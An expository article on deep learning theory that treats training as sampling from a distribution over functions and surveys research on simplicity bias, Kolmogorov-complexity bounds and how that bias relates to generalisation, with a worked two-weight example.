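# Training as sampling from a distribution over functions, and what it explains

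## What it means to draw a function at random

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training gradually changes these numbers until the formula gives the right answers on a set of worked examples. The numbers start out random, and most training methods involve further random choices, so two runs of the same method end with different parameters and sometimes produce networks that give different outputs for new inputs.

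One line of research treats a training run as a random draw from a probability distribution over functions, where a function is a complete list of which output goes with which input. On this view, a function's probability depends mainly on the share of all possible parameter settings that produce it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, offered this idea as an explanation for why networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on examples they were not trained on.

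### Training, error and seeds

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into an architecture (the formula, with its parameters θ still open), a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs, a loss L(θ) that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, and a learning rule. The standard learning rule is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

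θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The starting value of each parameter is usually drawn independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which computes the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, so the order of the examples also affects the path.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A network generalises when its test error is low.

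Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, called the seed. A training run's seed usually determines both its initial parameters and the order of its data, but this can vary even within a single paper. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both in the image experiments but only the initial parameters in the others. "Variation over seeds" can therefore refer to different combinations of sources of randomness.

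Initial parameters and data order contribute about equally to the variation between training runs, as far as anyone has measured. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a small test on a language model with 300 million parameters, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, so either source alone produces nearly all of the spread.

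*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports comparable figures for an image generator whose training has a third source of chance, fresh Gaussian noise in the loss at every step. On a standard score of image quality, the spread between seeds was 0.438 when all three sources varied, 0.336 when only the noise varied, 0.294 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.221 when only the data order varied. The squares of the last three figures add to more than the square of the first, so one cannot divide the spread among the sources as if they were independent errors that add.

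Even with a fixed seed, training runs can differ, because several processors working together may add numbers in a different order each time and round differently. *The FID Lottery* includes 24 retrainings in which only this rounding could vary, and it attributes the spread to the intended random draws rather than to rounding.

Averages such as loss and accuracy understate how much the seed can change the learned function. In the experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), neither kind of seed affected accuracy on inputs like those in training, but on unfamiliar inputs, changing the seed commonly moved accuracy by 10% or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90%. Two runs can have the same test error but learn different functions, which is a good reason for a theory to count functions as well as errors.

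An overparameterised network has many more parameters than training examples and can fit the same data in an enormous number of ways. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about 1.9 million parameters, to tell odd from even in 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They then looked at its answers on 100 other images, for which there are 2^100 possible combinations of answers, about 1.3 × 10^30. A network like this can produce any of those combinations while still classifying every training image correctly.

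Networks show this ability in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which networks memorised randomly assigned labels for photographs, and took not much longer to do so than to learn the true ones.

Most of the 10^30 combinations get about half of the test images wrong, but the trained networks got only about two wrong. The training data cannot explain this difference, because every combination fits the training data equally well. Something in the network or the training procedure must favour some functions over others.

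### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting θ of a network's parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes θ but leaves every output the same. Gradient descent changes the parameters, but how well the network generalises depends only on the function it ends up computing. A search that favoured no setting over another could still reach some functions far more often than others, because more settings produce them.

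Experiments use "function" in a narrower sense. Nobody can list a network's output on every possible image, so in their 2020 work Mingard and colleagues identify a function with its labels on a fixed list of inputs, made up of the training images and the 100 test images. They keep only networks that get the training images right, so the 100 test labels, each a zero or a one, are enough to specify a function. Two networks with the same test labels count as one function even if they would disagree about a 101st image. The probabilities can be measured only because of this coarse-graining, and any figure for "the probability of this function" depends on the list of inputs.

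The theory works with three probability distributions over functions. The plainest is the prior over functions, P(f). Draw the parameters at random, do no training, and see which function comes out:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the density the parameters are drawn from, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the part of parameter space that produces f, weighted by p, so "how much of parameter space" always means how much under some chosen p. Only the parameters are random, and the calculation uses no data.

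The Bayesian posterior over functions, P_B(f|S), brings in a training set S. It discards every function that gets any example in S wrong and rescales the rest so that they sum to one:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. One could sample from this distribution by drawing parameters at random until their function makes no errors on S, then recording that function. This takes 1/P(S) draws on average, which is impractical for most real problems, but the distribution is well defined even when no one can sample from it this way. The training set is fixed, and the only randomness is still in the draw of parameters. The procedure uses no gradients and follows no optimization path. The distribution is called "Bayesian" because its formula comes from Bayes' rule, and the prior need not represent anyone's beliefs.

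The training distribution, P_OPT(f|S), is the probability that a particular optimiser, such as SGD, ends at f when it trains on S. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and the optimiser runs until it meets a stopping rule. Mingard and colleagues stopped after the first complete pass with no training errors. They estimated the probabilities by training between ten thousand and a million networks and counting how often each function appeared. They describe P_OPT(f|S) as a measure of the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at f. This basin has no sharp boundary when the data order is random, because one starting point can lead to different functions under different orders.

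P_B and P_OPT use the same training set and candidate functions, but their definitions don't imply that they are equal. We have to measure whether they are close for real networks.

### A unit with two weights

We can work out all three distributions by hand for a single unit with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and no bias (the constant that units often add to their sum). Given an input (x₁, x₂), the unit outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the only inputs are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the outputs are the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. We can write each function as those three signs in order, so +−− means plus on (1,0) and minus on the other two.

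Of the eight possible strings of three signs, no weights produce ++− or −−+. If w₁ and w₂ are both positive, their sum cannot be negative, and if both are negative, their sum cannot be positive.

If we draw both weights independently from the same Gaussian centred on zero and plot the pair as a point in the plane, the probability density depends only on the distance from the origin. Every direction is therefore equally likely, and the probability of a function is the angle of its wedge divided by 360°. The function +++ requires both weights to be positive, which gives it a 90° wedge and a probability of 1/4. The function −−− requires both to be negative and has the same probability. The line w₁ + w₂ = 0 bisects the quadrant where w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, so +−+ and +−− get 45° each, or a probability of 1/8. The opposite quadrant splits in the same way into −++ and −+−.

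A theorem in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) provides an independent check. If a random unit of this kind has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, the number of input combinations on which it answers plus is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. With n = 2, the unit answers plus on 0, 1, 2 or 3 combinations, with probability 1/4 each. The maximum is 3 because the combination (0,0) always gives a sum of zero, which does not count as a plus.

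The wedges agree with this. The function +++ occupies a whole quarter of the plane, while +−+ and −++ each occupy only part of a quarter. The width of the Gaussian makes no difference, since multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any signs. In larger networks the probabilities are far more unequal and tend to favour simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias.

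Suppose the training set is a single example, in which the input (1,0) has the label plus. The settings with w₁ > 0 fit this example. They make up half the plane, so P(S) = 1/2 and guess and check needs two draws on average. Dividing the prior of each function that fits by 1/2 gives a posterior of 1/2 for +++, 1/4 for +−+ and 1/4 for +−−.

Training by small steps gives a different result. When the unit wrongly outputs minus, the perceptron rule, a simple form of gradient descent, adds a small multiple η of the input to the weights. Here the input is (1,0), so each correction adds η to w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. Training stops as soon as the unit classifies the example correctly.

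Half of all starts already have w₁ > 0 and take no steps, so they contribute their prior probabilities of 1/4 to +++ and 1/8 each to +−+ and +−−. The other half start with w₁ < 0, and the rule raises w₁ until it is barely positive and leaves w₂ unchanged. If w₂ is positive, the run ends at +++, which adds another 1/4. If w₂ is negative, w₁ + w₂ ends up negative too, except in the rare starts where w₂ is within a step of zero. The run then ends at +−−, which adds 1/4. In the limit of very small steps, the totals are 1/2 for +++, 1/8 for +−+ and 3/8 for +−−.

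| Function on (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Weights that produce it | Prior | Posterior after "(1,0) is +" | Small perceptron steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | both positive | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +−+ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| +−− | w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| −++ | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₂ larger in size | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
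| −+− | w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₁ larger in size | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| −−− | both negative | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| ++− and −−+ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single example there is no order to shuffle, so the only randomness is in the choice of starting weights, which determine the rest of the run. If η = 0.01, a run that starts at (−0.695, −0.4) reaches (0.005, −0.4) after seventy corrections, and its function is +−−. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.4) needs no corrections, and its function is +−+. The basin of +−− is its own 45° wedge plus the quadrant where both weights are negative. Together they cover 135° of the full 360°, which gives the 3/8.

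That figure depends heavily on the step size and the stopping rule. If the steps were very large, a single correction would make w₁ much larger than the magnitude of w₂, and the two smaller probabilities would swap, giving 3/8 for +−+ and 1/8 for +−−. If training continued after the first success, as it can with the logistic loss because that loss never reaches zero, w₁ would keep growing, and every start with a negative w₂ would eventually end at +−+. These changes don't affect the posterior. They also leave the probability of +++ at 1/2, because the one training example never changes w₂.

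### Three questions about a trained network

People who ask why a network behaves as it does may have any of these in mind:

1. Why do runs of this recipe usually generalise?
2. Why did this run end at this function?
3. How does this network compute the function?

Question 1 is about a population of runs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues interpret generalisation error as an average over runs of SGD. In the two-weight example, suppose the right answers are +++. On the two inputs outside the training set, the average error is then 3/8 under the posterior and 7/16 under small perceptron steps, both better than the 1/2 that coin flips would give. If the right answers were +−−, the posterior would average 5/8, worse than coin flips. We can therefore answer Question 1 by comparing a distribution over functions with the right answers for the task, without the details of any one run.

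Question 2 is about a single run and its history. The run that began at (−0.695, −0.4) ended where it did because w₂ started negative, the example moved only w₁, and training stopped as soon as w₁ crossed zero. If w₁ had started at 0.9, the run would have ended elsewhere.

In a large network, nobody can predict the outcome from the starting conditions like this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that during an early "chaotic" phase, even tiny disturbances reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect shrinks rapidly as training continues. Someone who has the seed can repeat the run, apart from rounding differences, and still not know which feature of the starting conditions determined the outcome.

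We can answer question 3 by looking at the network in its current state. The unit answers minus on (1,1) because it adds its two weights, −0.4 and 0.005, and the sum is negative. Searching for this kind of answer in large networks is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the field's aim as linking components and patterns of internal activation to specific capacities, such as translating or doing arithmetic, and contrasts this with merely observing inputs and outputs.

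Question 2 asks for what philosophers of science call an etiological explanation, which gives the causal history of a thing. Question 3 asks for a constitutive explanation, which describes the mechanism inside it. Wesley Salmon drew this distinction in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* illustrates it with an expanding balloon. The etiological explanation is that the temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that the molecules move faster on average, so together they press harder on the skin.

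The same entry sets apart "phenomenal" models, which describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the relevant causal structure between them, and so give no constitutive explanation. A function f is a description of this kind. The parameter-function map sends every network with the same behaviour to the same f, so P(f), P_B(f|S) and P_OPT(f|S) do not distinguish between two networks that compute the same function by different means.

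In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Ylikoski asks three questions about a drinking glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. We answer the first and third by citing earlier events, and the second by describing the glass's molecules and their bonds. Answering the second with the glass's history would be a category mistake, even if the history were true.

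To clear up confusion, Ylikoski spells out the contrast, for example by asking "fragile rather than what?" We can do the same for networks. "Why does this unit output minus on (1,1)?" may mean "why does it output minus when units from other runs of the same training recipe output plus?", and the answer then depends on the starting weights and the training steps. The question may also mean "why does it output minus when units with other weights output plus?", which we would explain using the current weights and how they combine.

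The answers to these separate questions can still depend on each other. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers who examine only the finished network risk telling just-so stories about it. A structure that looks important may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone is from evolution. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that unless you understand a model's origins, "you don't understand why anything works".

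Her 2023 essay is more measured than that remark. She grants that some simple claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property of the input, need no training history. Her main example comes from her own work, in which training text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds produced distinct clusters of models that generalised differently. Before treating the clusters as separate end points of training, she and her co-authors had to rule out that one was an earlier stage on the way to the other. Checkpoints saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

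Simon and colleagues see a similar gap in the wider field. In their view, interpretability research has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and much less work examines how and why those mechanisms form.

Ylikoski's account also covers such cases. Developmental explanations, such as how a fertilised egg becomes an adult animal, trace a causal process that changes the parts of the system whose capacities need explaining, so they mix causal with constitutive dependence. Training a network fits that description well. In the two-weight unit, the random start set one weight to −0.4 and training never changed it, so that weight is both part of the run's history and one of the two working parts of the finished unit.

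## Why random parameters give simple functions, 2014 to 2025

In networks with a few thousand weights, some functions are many orders of magnitude more probable than others, whereas in the two-weight unit the probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. The explanation of why the probable functions are simple grew out of research on evolution at the University of Oxford. The physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues were studying a different many-to-one map, from genetic sequences to the shapes of molecules.

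### The arrival of the frequent

RNA is a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit. The chain folds back on itself, and the resulting pattern of bonds is called its secondary structure. In genetic terms, the sequence of units is a genotype and the structure is a phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same structure, much as many parameter settings give the same function, and some structures have far more sequences than others. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that for chains of 20 units, the most frequent structure has about 10 orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest. That figure comes from folding every possible sequence, while the figure for chains of 100 units, over 50 orders of magnitude, is an estimate.

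Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, worked out how this unevenness affects a population under natural selection. In their simulations, fitter individuals were more likely to reproduce, and copying a sequence could introduce random mutations. They started a population on one structure and recorded how many generations each other structure took to first appear. The median wait was inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation of the current structure produces the new one, and this chance roughly tracks the new structure's share of all sequences. For RNA, the waits spanned about ten orders of magnitude, though the longest were extrapolated because the simulations ended before many of the reachable structures had appeared.

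They then set up a case with two structures that were both fitter than the starting one, and made the rarer one the fittest. The population was much more likely to settle on the frequent structure, even when the rare one was far fitter. The frequent structure appeared early and repeatedly, so it had often taken over before the rare one appeared. Schaper and Louis call this the arrival of the frequent.

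A structure's overall share of sequences only roughly predicted whether it would appear in the simulations, though, because the starting structure also mattered. Some structures with a large share were not one mutation away from any sequence of the starting structure, and many of these never appeared, although others with a similar share did.

Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that drawing sequences at random and folding them predicts very well how often each structure occurs in nature, even though the calculation leaves out selection. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (2026) finds uneven shares in all three biophysical maps it examines, which cover RNA, model proteins and self-assembling tiles.

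This still does not explain which outputs of a map will be frequent. To answer this question, the Oxford group turned to the theory of computation.

### Coin flips and short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print x. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. The choice of computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, so people usually ignore it for long strings.

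Now suppose that the program itself comes from coin flips. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the chance that the flips spell out one particular program of l bits is 2^−l. The shortest program for x therefore contributes 2^−K(x) to the probability of x, and longer programs that also print x can only add to this. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that they cannot add much. His coding theorem puts the probability between two limits:

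2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. Ignoring that constant, an output is about a thousand times more probable than another if its shortest program is ten bits shorter.

We cannot apply this directly to RNA or neural networks because no general method can compute K(x), nobody knows how large the constant is, and most maps in science are not universal computers. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived a weaker version that does not require a universal computer and works around the other two problems.

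Their argument starts from a map f and a size n for its inputs. A short program can run every possible input through f and list each output with its probability P(x). From that list, the program can build a code that assigns short codewords to frequent outputs, and a standard construction gives x a codeword of about 1 − log₂P(x) bits. Anyone who has f and n can then recover x from its codeword. So K(x|f,n), the length of the shortest program for x when f and n come for free, cannot exceed the length of the codeword by more than a constant. Turning this around gives

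P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1))

For example, an output that comes up once in every 1,024 draws has an 11-bit codeword. Given the map, that codeword is enough to specify the output, even if it looks intricate.

If the map itself has a short description, supplying it for free saves almost nothing, and K(x|f,n) is close to K(x). Dingle and colleagues then replace K(x) with a quantity that one can compute, K̃(x), usually based on how well a compression algorithm shrinks x. They put all the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b:

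P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

Dingle and colleagues write the second constant as −b, while Valle Pérez and colleagues use +b for networks. A rough value for a is log₂(N_O) divided by the largest K̃ of any output, where N_O is the number of outputs, and the default for b is zero. The inequality with K(x|f,n) is a theorem, but this last step is not. Dingle and colleagues call it an ansatz, meaning a form that one assumes and then tests.

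They expect it to hold for maps that meet five conditions:

- The description of the map is short compared with the description of a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear, because linear maps cannot favour any output.
- The map does not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compression algorithm.

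The bound described the data well for RNA chains of 55 units, a model of a cell's daily clock, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. It failed, as expected, for a map that breaks the first condition. This map multiplies a string of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s and records the sign of each result. It breaks the condition because the table takes 1,024 bits to write down, while each output has only 32. More than half of the inputs led to under 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. When Dingle and colleagues replaced the table with one whose rows were shifted copies of a single regular row, the frequent outputs became simple.

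The random table resembles a neural network layer with fixed weights and a varying input. The parameter-function map instead takes the weights as its input, so the resemblance doesn't count against the whole idea. To describe the map, one need only say how to place the weights in the architecture and evaluate the result. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that this description grows very slowly with the number of network inputs n, whereas a typical Boolean function of n inputs needs 2^n bits to describe.

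### What an upper bound leaves open

The bound sets only an upper limit on each output's probability, so a map can satisfy it without being biased. For example, a map that gives all N_O outputs the same probability, 1/N_O, has no bias, but it satisfies the bound for every output because the limit is never lower than 1/N_O with the values of a and b just given. Valle Pérez and colleagues state that the argument does not prove that any map is biased. It predicts the form that any bias would take, and only an experiment can show that networks are biased.

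The bound implies that very probable outputs are simple, but a simple output can still be very improbable. This cannot happen on a universal computer, because a simple output has a short program, and that program is one of the possible inputs. An ordinary map may have no such input. The maps that Dingle and colleagues tested have many outputs whose probability is far below the bound, and *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the further an output falls below it, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs can have only a small share of the total probability. A random input therefore usually gives an output near the bound, although an output picked from a list of all outputs may be far below it.

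Even if each simple output is more probable than each complex one, a random draw isn't necessarily likely to be simple. Complex outputs are far more numerous, so their total probability can be higher even if each is extremely rare. This matters a great deal for neural networks.

### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the bias in a network small enough to count the possible functions. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination. That gives 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They checked that the network can express almost all of them.

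They then drew parameters at random, recorded the function, and repeated this up to 10^10 times. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead some functions came up again and again. When the authors ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the counts closely followed a Zipf law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

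P(r) = 1 / (r ln N_O), with N_O = 2^128

The formula has no adjustable constants and gives the most frequent function a probability of about 1/89, or 1.1%. Changing the parameter distribution from Gaussian to uniform, or from narrow to wide, had very little effect on the curve.

The best-known result from this experiment, that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, is an extrapolation. The smallest probability that 10^10 draws can record is 10^−10, and the top probability is near 10^−2, so the counts cover about eight orders of magnitude. The rest comes from extending the fitted line to the last function. Under a law of this form, the first function is more probable than the last by a factor equal to the number of functions, which is 2^128, or about 10^38.5. The figure of 39 is that exponent rounded up, and it is right only if the line continues to the last function.

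That is a long extrapolation. By the same formula, only roughly the top 10^8 functions would be expected to appear at least once in 10^10 draws, and together they have about a fifth of the total probability. Most random draws therefore give a function from the part of the ranking that nobody has measured. Direct counts establish the bias among frequent functions, but the shape of the tail is a guess supported by a good fit.

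The paper tests whether the frequent functions are simple using Lempel-Ziv complexity, the measure Dingle and colleagues had used. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into the shortest pieces that have not occurred before. It cuts the 16-bit string 0101010101010101 into three pieces, which are 0, 1 and a long remainder that only repeats what came earlier. It cuts 0001101001000101 into six: 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ of the string's length. This gives 12 for the first string and 24 for the second. A string of identical bits gets log₂ of its length, which is 4 for 16 bits and 7 for the 128 bits that describe a function of seven inputs.

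In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low complexity. On a logarithmic plot, the upper edge of the data followed the straight line that the bound predicts. Functions that appeared only once were left out, because a single appearance in 10^8 draws is recorded as a probability of 10^−8 even if the true value is far lower. Plots from smaller samples show how this inflates the estimated probabilities of the rarest functions.

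They also tried a more realistic case, a four-layer convolutional network, which is a type of network designed for images. They drew its parameters at random 250 times and recorded how each resulting network sorted 1,000 photographs from the standard collection CIFAR10 into two classes. There are 2^1000 possible labellings, too many to estimate each one's probability by counting how often it appeared. They instead calculated the probabilities from a neural network Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. They also used a different measure of complexity, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs that have a nearby input with a different output. Probability and complexity again correlated strongly.

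This result depends on the quality of the approximation. For ten images of handwritten digits, where counting is possible, frequencies from 10^7 random networks agreed very well with those from the Gaussian process. For 1,000 inputs, the only check was to compare two approximations of the logarithm of the probability, which differed by less than about 10%. If the natural logarithm is −500, a 10% error changes the probability by a factor of about 10^21. The CIFAR10 test therefore supports the claim that simpler labellings are more probable, but it is much weaker evidence of how probable any particular labelling is.

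### Simple by which measure?

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so every experiment needs a substitute. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their analysis with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, the balance between zeros and ones in its output string, and two measures of how easily the output changes when an input bit flips. The plots looked similar each time. The researchers also found that the balance of zeros and ones does not fully explain the errors a trained network makes. Among target functions with equal numbers of each, the network still made fewer errors on those with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

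These measures correlate, but they can disagree sharply about particular functions. A one-line program can compute parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. But flipping any input changes the output, so parity's critical sample ratio is as high as possible, and as a Boolean expression in the standard "or of ands" form it needs 64 terms for seven inputs. So we cannot infer from the general correlation between probability and simplicity whether a random network is likely to compute parity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) uses functions of this family as training data because they are provably hard to learn. It also collects half a dozen rival definitions of "simple" from the literature, including low frequency, few straight pieces in the boundary between classes, and learnability by a model with few parameters. Paren expects these definitions to agree closely except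 on carefully constructed functions, which is probably fair, although parity is a well-known function.

### Architectures without the bias

All the networks so far used ReLU or similar units. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested how much of the bias comes from such choices. They drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a regular grid of points, which for two inputs gives a greyscale picture of the function. They measured each function's complexity in three ways: by its typical frequency when written as a sum of waves, by its typical order when written as a sum of polynomials, and by Lempel-Ziv compression.

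Almost every random ReLU network gave a smooth, simple picture, whatever its depth or weight size. With tanh (an S-shaped curve), sine or Gaussian-shaped activations, the pictures became much more complex as the network got deeper or the weights larger. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size for all activations. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, kept complexity near its lowest level at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, raised complexity even with ReLU. The number of units per layer made no difference.

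Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its parameters are the heights and offsets of a fixed set of waves, and its output is their sum. With random parameters it produces pictures like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless. The network meets Dingle and colleagues' first condition because it has a short description, but it is close to a linear map, which their fourth condition excludes. The tanh networks are harder to exclude because they have equally short descriptions and are clearly nonlinear. The bound does not predict that larger weights will make their typical functions complex. More generally, it is still unsettled which systems will show simplicity bias, as *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes.

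So only some neural network designs have a simplicity bias, and they are the ones people kept because they worked. Teney and colleagues suggest that this bias is part of why ReLU, residual connections and normalisation became popular, although the usual explanation is that they make training numerically stable.

### Why some functions take up more space

The codeword argument shows that frequent functions must be simple, but it doesn't identify what in a network's parameters makes them frequent. In *Renormalized entropy from symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) study one possible cause, namely changes to the parameters that leave the function unchanged. Their smallest example is the function f(x) = uvx, with parameters u and v. Doubling u and halving v gives the same function, so all the settings with a given product w = uv form a curve that extends to infinity.

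The volume of such a set is infinite. To compare functions, Portilheiro and colleagues therefore weight the parameters by a Gaussian, widen it step by step, and divide out the growth that all functions share. The weighted volume equals, up to a constant factor, the prior over functions for Gaussian parameters. For f(x) = uvx, with w = uv, the ratio of the weighted volumes for any two nonzero values of w tends to one as the Gaussian widens, so the symmetry causes no bias.

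When u and v are matrices, a bias remains. The function is then multiplication by a matrix W = UVᵀ, and more of the weighted volume lies near low-rank matrices, which map some directions of the input to zero. In ReLU networks, the bias is toward units that never switch on. Under some conditions this bias is so strong that nearly all the probability is on networks whose output is close to zero. Portilheiro and colleagues call this "heat death".

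In both cases, if moving the parameters a certain distance barely changes the function, a large region of parameter space stays close to that function. Functions that are insensitive to their parameters therefore take up more volume, and many of these are also simple in the ordinary sense. This is the most concrete explanation so far of why volumes differ, but it covers only a few tractable kinds of network. The calculation is for a noisy version of gradient descent that has run long enough to settle, and being insensitive to parameters is not the same as having a short program.

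### Turning the bias down

If networks generalise because of simplicity bias, weakening it should make them generalise worse. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) concede that the earlier work could not test this prediction, because there was no good way to change the bias much. Some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their performance.

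They solved this by using tanh networks, which respond to the size of the weights, as Teney and colleagues had seen. When the standard deviation σ_w of the random weights is around 1, a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units has nearly the same prior as a ReLU network. As σ_w increases, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias towards simple functions then weakens.

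For each of several target functions, networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 were trained from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. When the target was simple, the σ_w = 8 networks, which have a weaker bias toward simple functions, made far more errors. The most common function learned with σ_w = 1 was usually simpler than the target, while the functions learned with σ_w = 8 were usually more complex.

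It is surprising at first that σ_w = 8 does so badly, because its prior is still heavily biased. The authors estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. (This too is an extrapolation. The average is 3 × 10^−39, so the simplest functions would have a probability near 3 × 10^−14, far too small to show up in their 10^8 draws.) The trouble is the sheer number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2^K with complexity K. If each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), then all of them together have a probability proportional to

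2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When a = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. When a = 0.7, going from K = 20 to K = 120 raises the total probability at that complexity by a factor of 2^30, about a billion, so simple functions are almost never drawn. In the experiment, the distribution over complexity was nearly flat for σ_w = 1 and heavily tilted towards complex functions for σ_w = 8. On this account, generalisation depends on whether the bias towards simple functions is strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity, and a bias of 25 orders of magnitude was not strong enough.

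A further test discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit and raised the limit step by step. For a learner with no bias, which picks at random among the functions that fit the data, the error grew steadily as the limit rose. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit beyond the target's own complexity made little difference, because the network hardly ever learned the more complex functions, although it could have.

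This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed the bias and the errors changed with it. But changing σ_w changes more than the prior. Training also starts from weights drawn from the Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w, so the σ_w = 8 networks begin with much larger weights, which may affect the path of training. Training also used a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network currently gets wrong, which Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced because ordinary SGD often failed to fit Boolean functions perfectly.

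The advantage of the network with the stronger bias shrank as the target functions became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. This has to happen because, averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, no learner can beat any other on inputs it has not seen.

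## From a bias towards simplicity to good generalisation, 2018 to 2026

A bias towards simple functions can help only on tasks that suit it, because no learner beats any other when averaged over all targets. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of this "no free lunch" result by counting. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Each of the other 16 inputs still has 19 possible outputs, so 19^16 functions fit these examples, and exactly 19^15 of them give any particular output for the input 0. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after division by 19 also fits all three examples, and it gives 9 for the input 0.

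A Bayesian who gives every function the same prior probability therefore learns nothing about inputs outside the training set. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't help, because we can treat each earlier task as one example and count again. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a toy model of evolution, in which each creature computes one function and dies when it gets an input wrong. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

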